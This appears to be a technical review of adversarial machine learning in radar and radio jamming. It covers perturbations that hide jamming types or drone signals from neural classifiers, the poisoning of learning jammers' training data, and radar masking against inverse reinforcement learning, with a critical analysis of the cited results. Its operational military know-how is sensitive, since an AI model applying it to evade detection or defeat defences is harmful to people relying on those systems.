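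It is less clear how much a wrong label would impair the jammer. Modern deception jammers can replay a stored pulse almost perfectly, according to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*. Such a jammer doesn't need the right label, because it copies the pulse along with any perturbation in it, and the copy passes through the radar's matched filter as well as a real echo would. A disguise would matter more against a jammer that uses the label to decide which radar to jam first or to look up a prepared response in a threat library.

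### Jammers that disguise their jamming

A jammer can also deceive a radar by adding a perturbation that makes the radar misidentify the jamming. In *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self-Adaption DeepFool Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Li and Zhang (2024) searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the radar's neural network misclassify the type of jamming. In simulation, these perturbations substantially reduced the accuracy of three common image-recognition designs, and they reported that the jamming kept its original effect.

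Radios face the same threat. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Learning for Air Transportation Communication Jamming*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied the link between an aircraft and a control tower, where a receiver that misidentifies jamming could take the wrong countermeasure. Before any attack, their recogniser distinguished seven simulated types of jamming with 95% accuracy when the jamming was 6 dB above the noise.

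The damage depends heavily on the network. In *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025), a small perturbation cut a convolutional network's accuracy by 20%, to about 80%, in a test at 8 dB, while a modified transformer kept about 95%. Larger perturbations hurt the transformer too.

Xing and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this direction. They simulated ten types of jamming, six single and four composite. The single types include dense false targets, where the jammer sends several delayed copies of the radar pulse, and sweep jamming, where interference moves across the band. The classifiers take each signal's 2,000 I/Q samples directly as input.

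They used nine networks: four convolutional, three recurrent and two transformers. Recurrent networks read the signal in order and carry a running summary forward, and transformers can relate distant parts of the signal directly to one another. On a test set of 1,000 clean signals, all nine identified more than 98% correctly, and six made no errors.

The jammer has no access to the internals of the radar's network, so it computes its perturbation on one of the nine networks and tests it on the other eight, which gives 72 combinations. The perturbation can change each sample by at most 5% of the maximum amplitude.

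### Averaging over distortions

Delay, phase rotation and noise affect a jammer's perturbation in the air, just as they affect a radio's. Writing about attacks on wireless networks in general, Restuccia et al. (2022) argue that the attacker must include the channel's effect when calculating the perturbation.

Xing and colleagues include these distortions in the objective. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

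maximise E_T [ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the jamming signal, y its correct label and f the surrogate network. T is a distortion drawn at random, such as a delay, a phase rotation or added noise, and E_T is the average over many such draws. L is the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method, but this attack raises the average loss over many distorted versions of the input rather than the loss for one fixed input.

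Suppose the signal can arrive in three equally likely conditions. Change A raises the loss by 9 in the first condition but lowers it by 3 in each of the others. Change B raises it by 2 in all three. An attack computed only for the first condition would use A, which works a third of the time. An attack computed for the average would use B, because its average gain is 2, compared with 1 for A. Averaging therefore favours changes that do some damage in every condition over those that depend on a lucky alignment.

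The same reasoning may explain part of the improvement in transfer. A change that relies on the exact position of each sample may depend on a quirk of the surrogate that a different network is less likely to share. However, averaging made the attack less effective on the network it was computed for. In a comparison of variants, the full method succeeded on 85% of signals on that network, against 93% for the same attack without distortions.

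A jammer has an advantage over the separate helpers in the previous section because it sends its perturbation and its jamming from the same antenna. Both signals take the same path, so their phases rotate by the same angle. The jammer only has to find a perturbation that works at any angle, without matching the phase of another transmitter's signal.

### How well the attack transferred

Across the 72 combinations, the attack succeeded on an average of 67.01% of signals. The best of the eight earlier methods compared reached 56.65%. Several methods designed for images did worse than the basic fast gradient sign method, which reached 40.49%. One of them smooths the perturbation, which helps with images, but it reached only 30.33% here.

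The success rate depended on which kind of network the jammer used as its surrogate and which kind the radar had:

| Jammer's surrogate | Radar's network | Best earlier method | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.34% | 76.85% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.55% | 52.73% |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.55% | 60.07% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 36.95% | 42.55% |
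| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.38% | 66.50% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.37% | 71.17% |

The transformers were the hardest to fool, and using a transformer as the surrogate doesn't seem to be enough to fool them reliably. The published averages imply a success rate of about 86% between different convolutional networks but only about 40% between the two transformers. Two networks are too few to say much about transformers in general. Still, the jammer would need more than a surrogate from the right family, and a radar might gain some protection by running models of different kinds.

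The 67% average also covers a wide range. Perturbations crafted on one convolutional network succeeded against another 96% of the time, while the worst combinations had success rates only somewhat above 20%. A jammer in the field faces one particular radar and cannot predict where in this range its success rate will fall.

Xing and colleagues credit the improvement both to the physical distortions in the objective and to a step that cuts the signal into segments, but their tests suggest that the distortions achieve little without the cutting. When they applied each distortion to the whole signal, as a channel would, the average success rate was 47%, barely higher than the 44% for the same attack without distortions. It rose to 67% only when they cut the signal into a few random segments and distorted each one separately. A real channel would not normally rotate neighbouring segments of a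 short signal by unrelated angles, so most of the gain in transfer comes from a useful computational trick and little from physical realism.

### How realistic the simulation was

The claim that the perturbations would survive in the field depends more on realism. Xing and colleagues tested it by shifting the signals in time, rotating their phase and adding noise. Their attack's success rate stayed at 100% under every shift and rotation, while that of earlier methods fell to about 72% at some settings. As noise increased, the new attack kept working for as long as the classifier could still recognise the clean signals.

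These figures measure how often the perturbations kept working once the signals were distorted. The test used 256 preselected signals, apparently ones on which the perturbation already worked, and perturbations computed on a single network. The 100% is therefore not comparable with the 67%. The test also used the same kinds of distortion that the attack had averaged over. These did not include echoes off terrain or the frequency spread caused by fast-moving platforms, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

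The signals came from formulas, because recordings of real military engagements are classified. Near-perfect accuracy on clean signals suggests that the ten simulated types are easier to tell apart than real jamming would be. The study also describes only one dataset for all nine networks. In practice, a jammer's surrogate would learn from different data than the enemy's radar, and whether attacks would still transfer remains untested.

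The study also simulated the receiver, but the receiver's matched filter mattered less than the study's emphasis on physical fidelity suggests. The classifier reads the signal before the filter, so the perturbation can fool the classifier without passing through the filter. The study used the filter to check whether the false targets survived the perturbation. For a signal with dense false targets, the perturbation caused no measurable loss in the main peak and raised the noise floor by 5.8 dB.

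Xing and colleagues describe that rise as minor and within the tolerance of the radar's detector. But 5.8 dB is a factor of 3.8, so the perturbation added nearly three times the power already in the noise floor. Radars commonly keep their false-alarm rate constant by estimating the surrounding noise and setting the detection threshold a fixed ratio above it. If the noise estimate rises by 5.8 dB, so does the threshold, and the weakest false targets may disappear, though strong ones should still be detected. The study did not run such a detector, so its claim of tolerance is untested. The rise could also help the radar detect that something has changed.

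The tests also did not put an ordinary receiver filter in front of the classifier. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, such a filter undid more than half of the older attacks' successes. It could also weaken the results here, because this method, like those attacks, moves samples by the sign of a gradient.

Speed is another obstacle. Computing one perturbation took 0.80 seconds, 40,000 times the length of the radar's pulse. Xing and colleagues say an engagement requires a response within microseconds, and they propose training a network to produce perturbations in a single step. Until such a network is available, a jammer could prepare perturbations in advance for the pulses it expects. Varying the radar's pulses would make this harder, because false echoes are copies of the pulse, so a new pulse changes the signal for which the jammer computed its perturbation.

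The attack worked less well on some types of jamming. In plots of the networks' internal features, it moved sweep jamming and comb jamming (interference concentrated at several separate frequencies) only a short distance from their correct groups. These types seem to have patterns too distinctive for such a small perturbation to hide.

### What a wrong label would cost the radar

As in the communication experiments, any wrong label counts as a successful attack, and the simulated radar never chooses a countermeasure. Whether the mistake would harm the radar's performance depends on how the radar uses the label.

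Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, describe a radar that both recognises jamming and responds to it. A classifier sorts the jamming into three types: noise aimed at the radar's frequency, false targets at the wrong distance, and dense clusters of false targets. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then selects the next waveform using the classifier's label and measurements from a passive radar, which receives signals but does not transmit.

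The radar changes frequency in response to both the aimed noise and the simple false targets, so confusing the two may alter which frequencies it picks, but it would still switch. The passive radar's measurements also limit the harm, because knowing which frequencies the jammer occupies is useful even when the jamming is mislabelled. A mistake does more harm when the two types of jamming need different countermeasures, as false distances and false speeds do.

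Some protective measures don't use a label. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* covers methods that vary the pulses to prevent deception, so that a stored copy is out of date, and methods that compare what several separated receivers observe. A false echo timed to look right from one position may look wrong from another. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that combined active and passive radars to pick out false targets by their direction or distance. The survey also discusses small spectral errors that a jammer's digital memory introduces when it stores a pulse's phase coarsely. A perturbation designed to fool a neural network would not necessarily remove these errors or make the geometry consistent.

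A radar can also recover from a wrong label over time. It receives many pulses, so it could detect that its chosen counter isn't working and try another. The delay may still be enough for a jamming aircraft to break a missile radar's lock.

Even a modest chance of such a delay could be worthwhile for the jammer. The radios in the previous section had to accept bit errors or use 2 to 4 dB more power to disguise their signals. A jammer has no message to protect, and a perturbation capped at 5% of the maximum amplitude takes little of its power. If it can compute the perturbation in time, it loses little when the disguise fails, provided the false targets still look convincing and the higher noise floor doesn't reveal the jammer.

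## Simulations of misleading a jammer that learns from its target's behaviour

A jammer can learn from its target's behaviour over time, including when the target transmits, which pulses it uses and how it responds to a manoeuvre. The target can mislead such a jammer by acting differently, without computing a perturbation for every sample of its waveform. But to do this, the target has to depart from the behaviour that would otherwise serve it best.

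### A jammer that predicts successful transmissions

In the founding study, *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) simulated a transmitter that shares one channel with an unrelated source of traffic. At the start of each time slot, the transmitter measures the power on the channel, and a small neural network uses the ten latest measurements to label the channel idle or busy. If the label is "idle", the transmitter sends one packet. The receiver sends back a short acknowledgement for each packet that arrives.

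The jammer cannot copy the transmitter's network because it measures different power levels from its own location and has no access to the labels. Instead, it trains its own network to predict, from its ten latest measurements, whether an acknowledgement will follow. It only needs to detect acknowledgements, not decode them. After training, it jams every slot in which the network predicts a success.

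Without jamming, the transmitter delivered 383 packets in 500 slots, or 0.766 packets per slot. The learned jammer cut this to 0.050. It missed only 16 of the 383 slots in which a packet would have arrived, and it wasted power on 17 of the other 117.

Erpek and colleagues compared the learning jammer with two simpler ones. A random jammer, active in half of the slots, reduced the transmitter's throughput to 0.383 packets per slot. A sensing-based jammer, which transmits whenever the power in the current slot exceeds a threshold, reduced it to 0.140 at the most effective threshold.

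"Best" here means the threshold that balanced missed packets against wasted jamming, not the one that reduced throughput most. At a lower threshold, the sensing-based jammer missed fewer than 1% of the packets, compared with 4% for the learned jammer, so it would probably have pushed throughput below 0.050. But it would have used more power, since the published error rates suggest that it would have jammed about 450 of the 500 slots, against 384 for the learned jammer. The comparison with the random jammer is also uneven, because a random jammer active in 384 slots would have left throughput at about 0.18, not 0.383. Prediction mainly lets the learned jammer use less power. When Erpek and colleagues capped its average power at 40% of the maximum, it concentrated its power on the slots it predicted with most confidence and still held throughput to 0.170.

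### Poisoning the jammer's training data

The transmitter defends itself by deliberately acting wrongly in some slots, either staying silent on an idle channel or transmitting on a busy one. The jammer records what happened and trains on it, so the transmitter is poisoning the jammer's training data.

The transmitter picks these slots with its own network, which gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. It puts its wrong actions in slots where the score is far from the threshold, because the network is confident there. When the channel is plainly idle, the transmitter would almost always send, so the jammer's most reliable rule is to expect a transmission in these slots, and silence contradicts that rule. A wrong action in a doubtful slot would change little of what the jammer learns, because it sees mixed outcomes there anyway.

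The table gives throughput in packets per slot as the share of wrong actions rises. The "no jammer" column is calculated by doubling the random-jammer results, since that jammer hits half the slots.

| Slots with wrong actions | Packets the learned jammer misses | No jammer | Learned jammer | Sensing-based jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
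| 10% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.306 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.54 | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.268 |
| 40% | 36% | 0.46 | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.38 | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.192 |

Throughput under the learned jammer is roughly the share of packets the jammer misses times the throughput with no jammer. At 20% wrong actions this gives 0.33 × 0.61 = 0.20. The simulated value is slightly higher, at 0.216, because a few packets get through despite being jammed. Going from 0% to 20% wrong actions multiplies the jammer's misses by eight and reduces the throughput with no jammer by only a fifth, so throughput under jamming rises. Beyond 20%, the misses hardly increase, but the throughput with no jammer keeps falling.

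Even the best setting recovers only 28% of the original throughput. Moving the jammer from 10 to 20 units away from the receiver had a larger effect in Erpek and colleagues' simulations, raising throughput from 0.050 to 0.436 without deception.

Against the two simple jammers, wrong actions only do harm. The random jammer ignores what the transmitter does, so each idle slot that the transmitter skips is a lost chance to send. Wrong actions in 20% of slots reduce throughput by 20%, from 0.383 to 0.306. The sensing-based jammer only compares the power in the current slot with a fixed threshold, so there is no training for the transmitter to corrupt. This jammer still detects the power and jams when the transmitter sends on a busy channel, and a transmitter that stays silent on an idle channel gives up packets that might have gone undetected. Throughput falls from 0.140 to 0.120.

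A transmitter may not know which kind of jammer it faces, so Erpek and colleagues have it try different percentages of wrong actions and keep the one that gives the highest throughput. In the simulation, the transmitter settled on 20% against the learned jammer and zero against the other two.

The search works because the simulated jammer trained a new network at each level of defence. A jammer that had finished training before the defence began would have no false examples in its data, so the deliberate errors would reduce throughput for almost no benefit. The jammer's operator could also respond by switching methods. When the transmitter deliberately acts wrongly in 20% of slots, the sensing-based jammer leaves it a throughput of 0.120, compared with 0.216 for the learned jammer. The simpler sensing-based jammer is then the better choice, and the contest becomes a game in which each side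 chooses a method.

The jammer might also learn the deception, because a fixed rule selects the slots for wrong actions. With enough data, it could discover that its target tends to stay silent after the clearest signs of an idle channel. The simulated jammer had only 500 training examples, and Erpek and colleagues did not test whether more would help.

They did test a jammer that collected only ten real examples. It used a generative adversarial network (a pair of networks, one of which generates data while the other is trained to distinguish it from real data) to produce 500 more. This reduced its misses from 21% to 11%, about the same as with 500 real examples. They did not test the defence against this version, which could be easier to poison because two false examples among the original ten would probably affect many of the generated ones.

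### The jammer as poisoner

Jammers can also corrupt a transmitter's data. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated an adversary that transmits only during the short period in which the transmitter measures the channel. The transmitter then mistakes an idle channel for a busy one and stays silent. The attack cut throughput from 98.96% to 3.13% of what a perfect detector of idle slots would achieve. Jamming the packets themselves with the same energy cut it only to 41.67%, because a packet lasts much longer than a measurement.

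The adversary can also interfere only while the transmitter gathers data to retrain its network. This reduced throughput to 87.27%. The loss is much smaller, but it persists after the interference stops, when there is no jamming signal left to detect.

The transmitter again defended itself by taking some wrong actions in slots where its network was confident. This raised throughput from 3.13% to 76.04%, a far better recovery than the 28% in the earlier study. The two studies used different attacks and simulated channels, so comparing them doesn't show why the defence did so much better.

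### Decoys that leave the model alone

Other methods exploit a jammer's reactions without corrupting what it has learned. In *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (2024), decoy transmissions trigger a jammer with a fixed average power. The more often it transmits, the less power it can use against each real message. In simulation, the decoys reduced the peak age of information, a measure of how stale the receiver's latest update becomes, by about 7% to 11%. The set-up favoured the decoy because its channel to the jammer was 3 dB better than the transmitter's.

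Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Collaborative Jamming Deception for UAV Communications*, expose an entire band as bait so that a reactive jammer diverts part of its power there. *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a defence for mobile networks that steers a learning-based jammer towards unused blocks of time and frequency.

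A decoy has to keep transmitting to keep drawing the jammer's power, whereas a poisoned model goes on making mistakes until the jammer retrains it. However, decoys can work even on a jammer that never trains in the field. They fail if the jammer can tell them from real traffic, and some jammers watch for such deception. The countermeasures in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* are therefore designed to keep the energy on the monitored bands looking ordinary to the jammer's detectors.

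### Jammers trained by reinforcement learning

Erpek and colleagues' jammer decides only whether to transmit, while jammers trained by reinforcement learning choose among more actions. In *Joint Optimization of Jamming Type Selection and Power Control*, Pan, Li and colleagues designed one for use against a multifunction radar, which switches between modes as its surroundings change. At each step, the jammer uses a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, to pick a type of jamming and a power level.

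*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on these learning systems by what the attacker alters: the state the system observes, its actions, its rewards or the model itself. A radar can alter the state without breaking into the jammer, because the radar's pulses are part of what the jammer observes.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack of this kind. The radar first records how the jammer acts in different situations and trains a surrogate model to make the same choices (behaviour cloning). It then uses the surrogate's gradient to find which changes to the radar's pulse parameters, such as pulse length, frequency or the interval before the next pulse, would push the jammer towards a different action. After each adjustment, the method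 resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, so the radar never has to send a pulse it cannot produce.

The radar has an advantage over a radio that tries to fool a modulation classifier, because it can observe the jammer's choice from the jamming it receives, whereas the radio never has access to the classifier's label. The radar's surrogate still depends on the radar recognising the jamming correctly, so a jammer that disguises its jamming would corrupt the surrogate.

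Changing pulse parameters should also be more robust than changing individual samples. A jammer measures the same pulse length however the channel rotates the phase and wherever its recording window begins. But there are only a few parameters to change, compared with 256 numbers in the earlier linear example, so either each must change by more or the jammer's policy must already be close to choosing a different action. A policy is closest to switching when two actions look about equally good, and if they really are equally good, the jammer loses nothing by switching.

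Zhang and colleagues looked at the radar's ability to detect targets under jamming, so a harmless switch would not count as a success. Their abstract reports that the altered pulses disrupted the jammers and improved detection, but it gives no figures. It also doesn't report how much the altered pulses impaired the radar's own measurements, only that the parameters stayed within their ranges.

It is also unclear how much the radar must know about the jammer. The abstract calls the method black-box, but it describes "aligning" the surrogate's parameters with the jammer's and does not explain how the radar would obtain the jammer's parameters.

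Radios that learn to avoid jamming have the same weakness. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that small errors in what the radio senses can make its policy choose a poor action, and tries to make the policy tolerate these errors. The paper considers errors from faulty sensors, but a jammer could cause them deliberately.

### Inferring a radar's objective

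A radar that adapts to its target reveals its own objective. Suppose an aircraft varies its manoeuvres and observes how the radar redistributes its effort each time. After enough exchanges, the aircraft can estimate the radar's utility function, the quantity the radar maximises, and design interference that reduces it most. Inferring an objective from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

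Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, studied how the radar could spoil this inference. They model the radar as a shopper with a budget:

maximise u(β) subject to α · β ≤ 1

Here β lists how precisely the radar measures each component of the target's motion, and u is the radar's utility function. The target's manoeuvres determine α, which sets how much of the budget each unit of precision uses. The observer knows α, sees β and wants to find u.

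The observer uses Afriat's theorem, a result from economics. Under this theorem, a finite record of prices and purchases fits some utility function if and only if a certain set of inequalities has a solution. Suppose that in the first exchange precision costs 0.2 per unit in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and the radar spends its whole budget of 1 on 4 units in the first direction and 2 in the second. In the second exchange the prices swap, and the radar spends the same budget on 2 units and 4. In the first exchange, 2 and 4 units would have cost only 0.8, so the radar must have preferred 4 and 2. In the second, 4 and 2 units would have cost only 0.8, so it must have preferred 2 and 4. No utility function that rises with precision allows both preferences.

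If the radar had instead bought 3 and 4, then 4 and 3, each purchase would have cost 1.1 at the other exchange's prices, so there would be no contradiction. A set of utility functions would then fit the record, and the observer would use that set as its estimate.

### How the radar hides it

The radar can hide its objective by moving its responses towards a contradiction. Pattanayak and colleagues define a margin, which measures how far the radar's true utility function is from failing the inequalities. A radar that always responds optimally gives its true utility function a large margin, which makes it a high-confidence guess for the observer. The masking method looks for the responses that solve

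minimise Σₖ [u(βₖ*) − u(βₖ)] subject to M ≤ (1 − η) · M*

where βₖ* is the best response in exchange k, βₖ is the response that the radar actually gives, M* is the margin under the best responses and M is the margin after masking. The radar chooses η between 0 and 1. With η at 0.9, its true utility function keeps at most a tenth of its usual margin and sits near the edge of the observer's set, where it looks like a poor explanation of the data.

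When the observer measures every response exactly, the method guarantees that the margin falls by at least the chosen share. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which restates the method, notes that the problem is nonconvex, so a solver may settle on responses that are worse for the target than necessary.

How much the radar must change its response to hide its utility function also depends on the function itself. In the simulations, hiding a function built from squares of the precisions took about a tenth of the change needed to hide one built from square roots.

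A real observer's measurements are noisy, so it uses a statistical test. It sets a significance level, which caps the chance of wrongly rejecting a radar that does maximise a utility function. The radar now tries to keep its utility loss low while raising the probability that its true utility function fails the test, and a weight sets how much confusing the observer counts relative to the loss. Pattanayak and colleagues present this as pushing the observer's error above a set level for a given tolerance of loss. However, the optimisation uses the weight instead of a fixed level, so the radar has to try different weights to find the error and loss that each one produces.

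### What the masking cost

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars*, report how much performance the radar gives up to mislead the observer in a simulation with 20 exchanges. In the table, "Error" is the probability that the true utility function fails the observer's test.

| Weight on confusing the observer | Error, 5% significance | Utility loss | Error, 20% significance | Utility loss |
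|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |

An observer that tests at 20% significance rejects more readily, so it is easier to fool. A small loss produces most of the confusion, but the last part can require a much larger one. At 20% significance, raising the error from 0.83 to 1 quadrupled the loss.

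Pattanayak and colleagues call these losses small but don't give the utility to compare them with. With their utility function and range of manoeuvres, the best possible utility works out at about 1.2 per exchange, or 23 over all 20. If the losses are totals, as the sum in the radar's objective suggests, 0.043 is about 0.2% of the best possible utility and 0.4 is under 2%. If they are averages per exchange, 0.043 is about 4% and 0.4 is about a third. The utility also doesn't translate directly into metres of tracking error, which a radar operator would want to know.

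The solver did not always find the best available responses. At 5% significance, the largest weight gave both a higher error and a lower loss than the next-largest weight, so the radar could have done better at the lower weight by using the responses found for the largest.

The error figures may also overstate how well the masking works. They apply to a test of the true utility function alone, while the observer's test accepts the radar if any utility function fits. The observer therefore rejects the radar at most as often as the table indicates, and possibly much less often.

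### Observers that the masking does not cover

The method assumes the observer does not know about the masking. This is a strong assumption, because unless the masking is complete, the true utility function remains inside the observer's set. An observer that expected deception could search the edges of the set instead of favouring the middle. Pattanayak and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest treating it as a game.

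They also assume that the radar knows which inference method the observer uses, even when they extend the masking to methods other than Afriat's test. When the measurements are noisy, the radar must also know how the noise is distributed. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (2024) starts instead from Fisher information, which measures how much a set of observations can reveal about an unknown value and limits the accuracy of any unbiased estimate. A defence built on this measure could in principle depend less on guessing the observer's algorithm.

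Finally, the target makes all its manoeuvres first, and the radar then plans all its responses at once. A radar tracking a real aircraft would have to respond to each manoeuvre before seeing the next. Methods for inferring a radar's objectives are moving towards this step-by-step setting. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target updates its estimate of a radar's reward function while the radar chases it. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) sorts a radar's behaviour into groups and estimates a separate reward function for each, rather than assuming the radar has one objective. This suits radars that switch between tasks.

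As in the classifier experiments, no jammer acts on what the observer infers, so the simulations cannot show how much jamming the masking would prevent.

### What each method assumes about the opponent

All three methods corrupt what the opponent learns, and in each the target pays for this with its own performance.

| Method | What the opponent learns from | What the target gives up | What must be true of the opponent |
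|---|---|---|---|
| Erpek and colleagues | Whether packets succeed | Packets in slots with wrong actions | It trains while the deception is running |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pulse parameters, through its policy | Free choice of pulses, at a cost the abstract doesn't state | It acts enough like the surrogate |
| Pattanayak and colleagues | The radar's responses to manoeuvres | Some utility in each batch | It uses a known inference method and doesn't suspect masking |

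Deception reduces the target's own performance whether or not these assumptions hold, so the target needs a way to tell if it is working. Erpek and colleagues' transmitter can count its own acknowledgements and stop taking wrong actions when they don't help. A radar attacking a jammer's policy can observe the jamming it receives in response. A radar that masks its objective gets no such feedback, because the observer draws its conclusions silently, so the radar may keep sacrificing performance to mislead an aircraft that isn't trying to infer anything.

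Timing further complicates the decision, because a wrong action loses a packet immediately but helps only after the jammer has trained on it. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most studies of learned anti-jamming treat each slot as a separate decision, and that policies trained this way fail against a jammer that adapts to the transmitter. Such a policy would also never take a wrong action to poison a jammer, because within a single slot that action only loses a packet.

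## Tests with real radio transmissions

The attacks described so far ran in simulation, where the experimenter controls what happens to a signal between transmitter and receiver. With real radios, the experimenter loses much of that control. In this section, "over the air" means real transmission, whereas Kim and colleagues used the term for a modelled channel. The tests below used radios in fixed positions, mostly a few metres apart.

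### Imitating another radio

In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) combined recordings, simulated channels and live radios. Much of their work concerned radio fingerprinting, which identifies an individual transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. They trained one fingerprinting network on recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and another on recordings of 500 aircraft broadcasting their positions. A third network classified the 24 modulation types in a later version of RadioML.

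Restuccia and colleagues tested the white-box attacks on these three networks without live transmission, by passing each perturbation through a simulated channel and adding it to stored signals. Their best-known result is a threefold loss of accuracy in the modulation network, which was 60% accurate before the attack. This loss occurred only when the simulated channel had no fading. With fading and a strong signal, the attack halved the accuracy. The Wi-Fi fingerprinting network identified only 40% of signals before any attack. For the ten devices it recognised best, the attack cut accuracy from 70% to 20% in some cases.

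For the live test, the researchers hung antennas from the ceiling of an office of about 210 square metres. They trained a network to tell apart five radios of the same model, all sending the same Wi-Fi signal. It identified 59% of transmissions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then used five other radios to impersonate the originals. The impersonation succeeded 20% of the time with the radios' ordinary signals, 30% with replayed recordings of the originals, and 97% when a learned filter reshaped the signal before transmission.

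Restuccia and colleagues blame the channel for the replay's poor result. But a replayed signal also picks up the imperfections of the eavesdropper's receiver and the imitator's transmitter, so the test doesn't isolate the channel's effect.

The 97% is well above the 59% at which the network recognised the genuine radios, so the filter had found signals that the network matched to each radio more often than the radio's own. Restuccia and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the filter needs the network's score for every class while it learns, and an enemy jammer will not supply those scores. The filter also needed a lot of freedom, because under a limit a hundred times tighter, the network put all its signals in a single class. Restuccia and colleagues compared the attack with replay, not with noise of equal power.

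### Hiding a modulation over a few feet

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) addressed jamming more directly in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*. The work, funded by the US Navy, aimed to hide a signal's modulation from reactive jammers and interception systems.

Computing a new perturbation for every signal takes too many gradient steps for a radio that sends millions of samples per second. Sandler and colleagues therefore prepared universal perturbations, single patterns that each mislead the classifier on many different signals. A second version, with one pattern for each modulation type, worked better. In both versions, the radio only has to add a stored pattern to what it sends.

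Sandler and colleagues tested a white-box attack on a classifier they had trained, sending RadioML signals from one software-defined radio to another 4 feet (1.2 metres) away, at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. In simulation, the classifier identified 82.5% of clean signals at SNRs above 10 dB. Over the 4-foot link, accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7% lower for crafted ones. They attribute the drop to training the classifier only on simulated signals. If these figures are percentage points, the gap between clean and crafted signals shrank by only 1.7 points, so the attack had nearly the same effect over the air as in simulation. Moving the radios 16 feet apart, and then blocking the direct path, changed accuracy by less than 1%.

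They also transmitted signals from a dataset of their own, on which the classifier had scored above 99% in simulation. This test included two controls: random noise as strong as the perturbation, and a scrambled copy of the perturbation. Neither reduced accuracy substantially, while the crafted pattern did. (Sandler and colleagues plot the accuracies under attack but don't state them.)

The perturbation did little harm to the message. At 4% of the signal's power, it raised the average bit error rate by less than 1% compared with noise of equal power. However, the simulated receiver recovered the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with the transmitted one, which a real receiver doesn't have.

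In a final test, a separate radio sent the perturbation with random delays, and the attack was only moderately less effective. A single device could therefore protect several older radios that cannot alter their own waveforms.

A link this short can show that a perturbation survives conversion to an analogue signal, transmission between two antennas and conversion back, but not that it would survive at long range. The signal lost 11.8 dB between 4 and 16 feet, close to the 12 dB expected in open space, but it was strong to begin with. In a separate simulation, Sandler and colleagues added noise after the perturbation, as a receiver does. With enough noise, the universal patterns had no effect. Perturbations computed for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation, but they take too long to compute.

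Suppose the signal at 16 feet is 40 dB above the receiver's noise and the perturbation is 14 dB below the signal, or 26 dB above the noise. In open space, the perturbation falls to the noise level at 20 times that distance, or about 100 metres, where the signal is still 14 dB above the noise and easy to classify. More transmit power would extend this range but make the radio easier to find.

### Hiding a drone from a detector

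*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent live test. It used a separate transmitter, which shared no timing with the drone's signal, to hide that signal from neural networks that detect drones by radio. The test is relevant to jamming because a jammer's first task is also to find a signal.

The detector turns 8.5 milliseconds of radio recording into a picture of frequency against time. An object-detection network then draws boxes around the transmissions and identifies the drone. Gazit and colleagues computed a pattern about half a millisecond long, with a tenth of the drone signal's power, and transmitted it in a loop. While computing it, they shifted it in time at random so it would work wherever the detector's window began. They also penalised any change in how the network detected other drones.

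The researchers trained the pattern on surrogates of all five detector designs, using different recordings from those used to train the real detectors. The deceiving side therefore had no access to the detectors' internals, but it knew which designs to expect, and its recordings came from the same equipment.

The table shows results for one drone model, the Mavic 2 Zoom. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more signals with fewer false alarms. The first three columns of results are for perturbations added digitally, and the last two are for live transmissions in an office with the drone 7 metres from the receiver.

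| Detector | Precision, clean | Precision, equal noise | Precision, crafted | Missed live, clean | Missed live, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 3.0% | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.3% | 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 9.6% | 100% |
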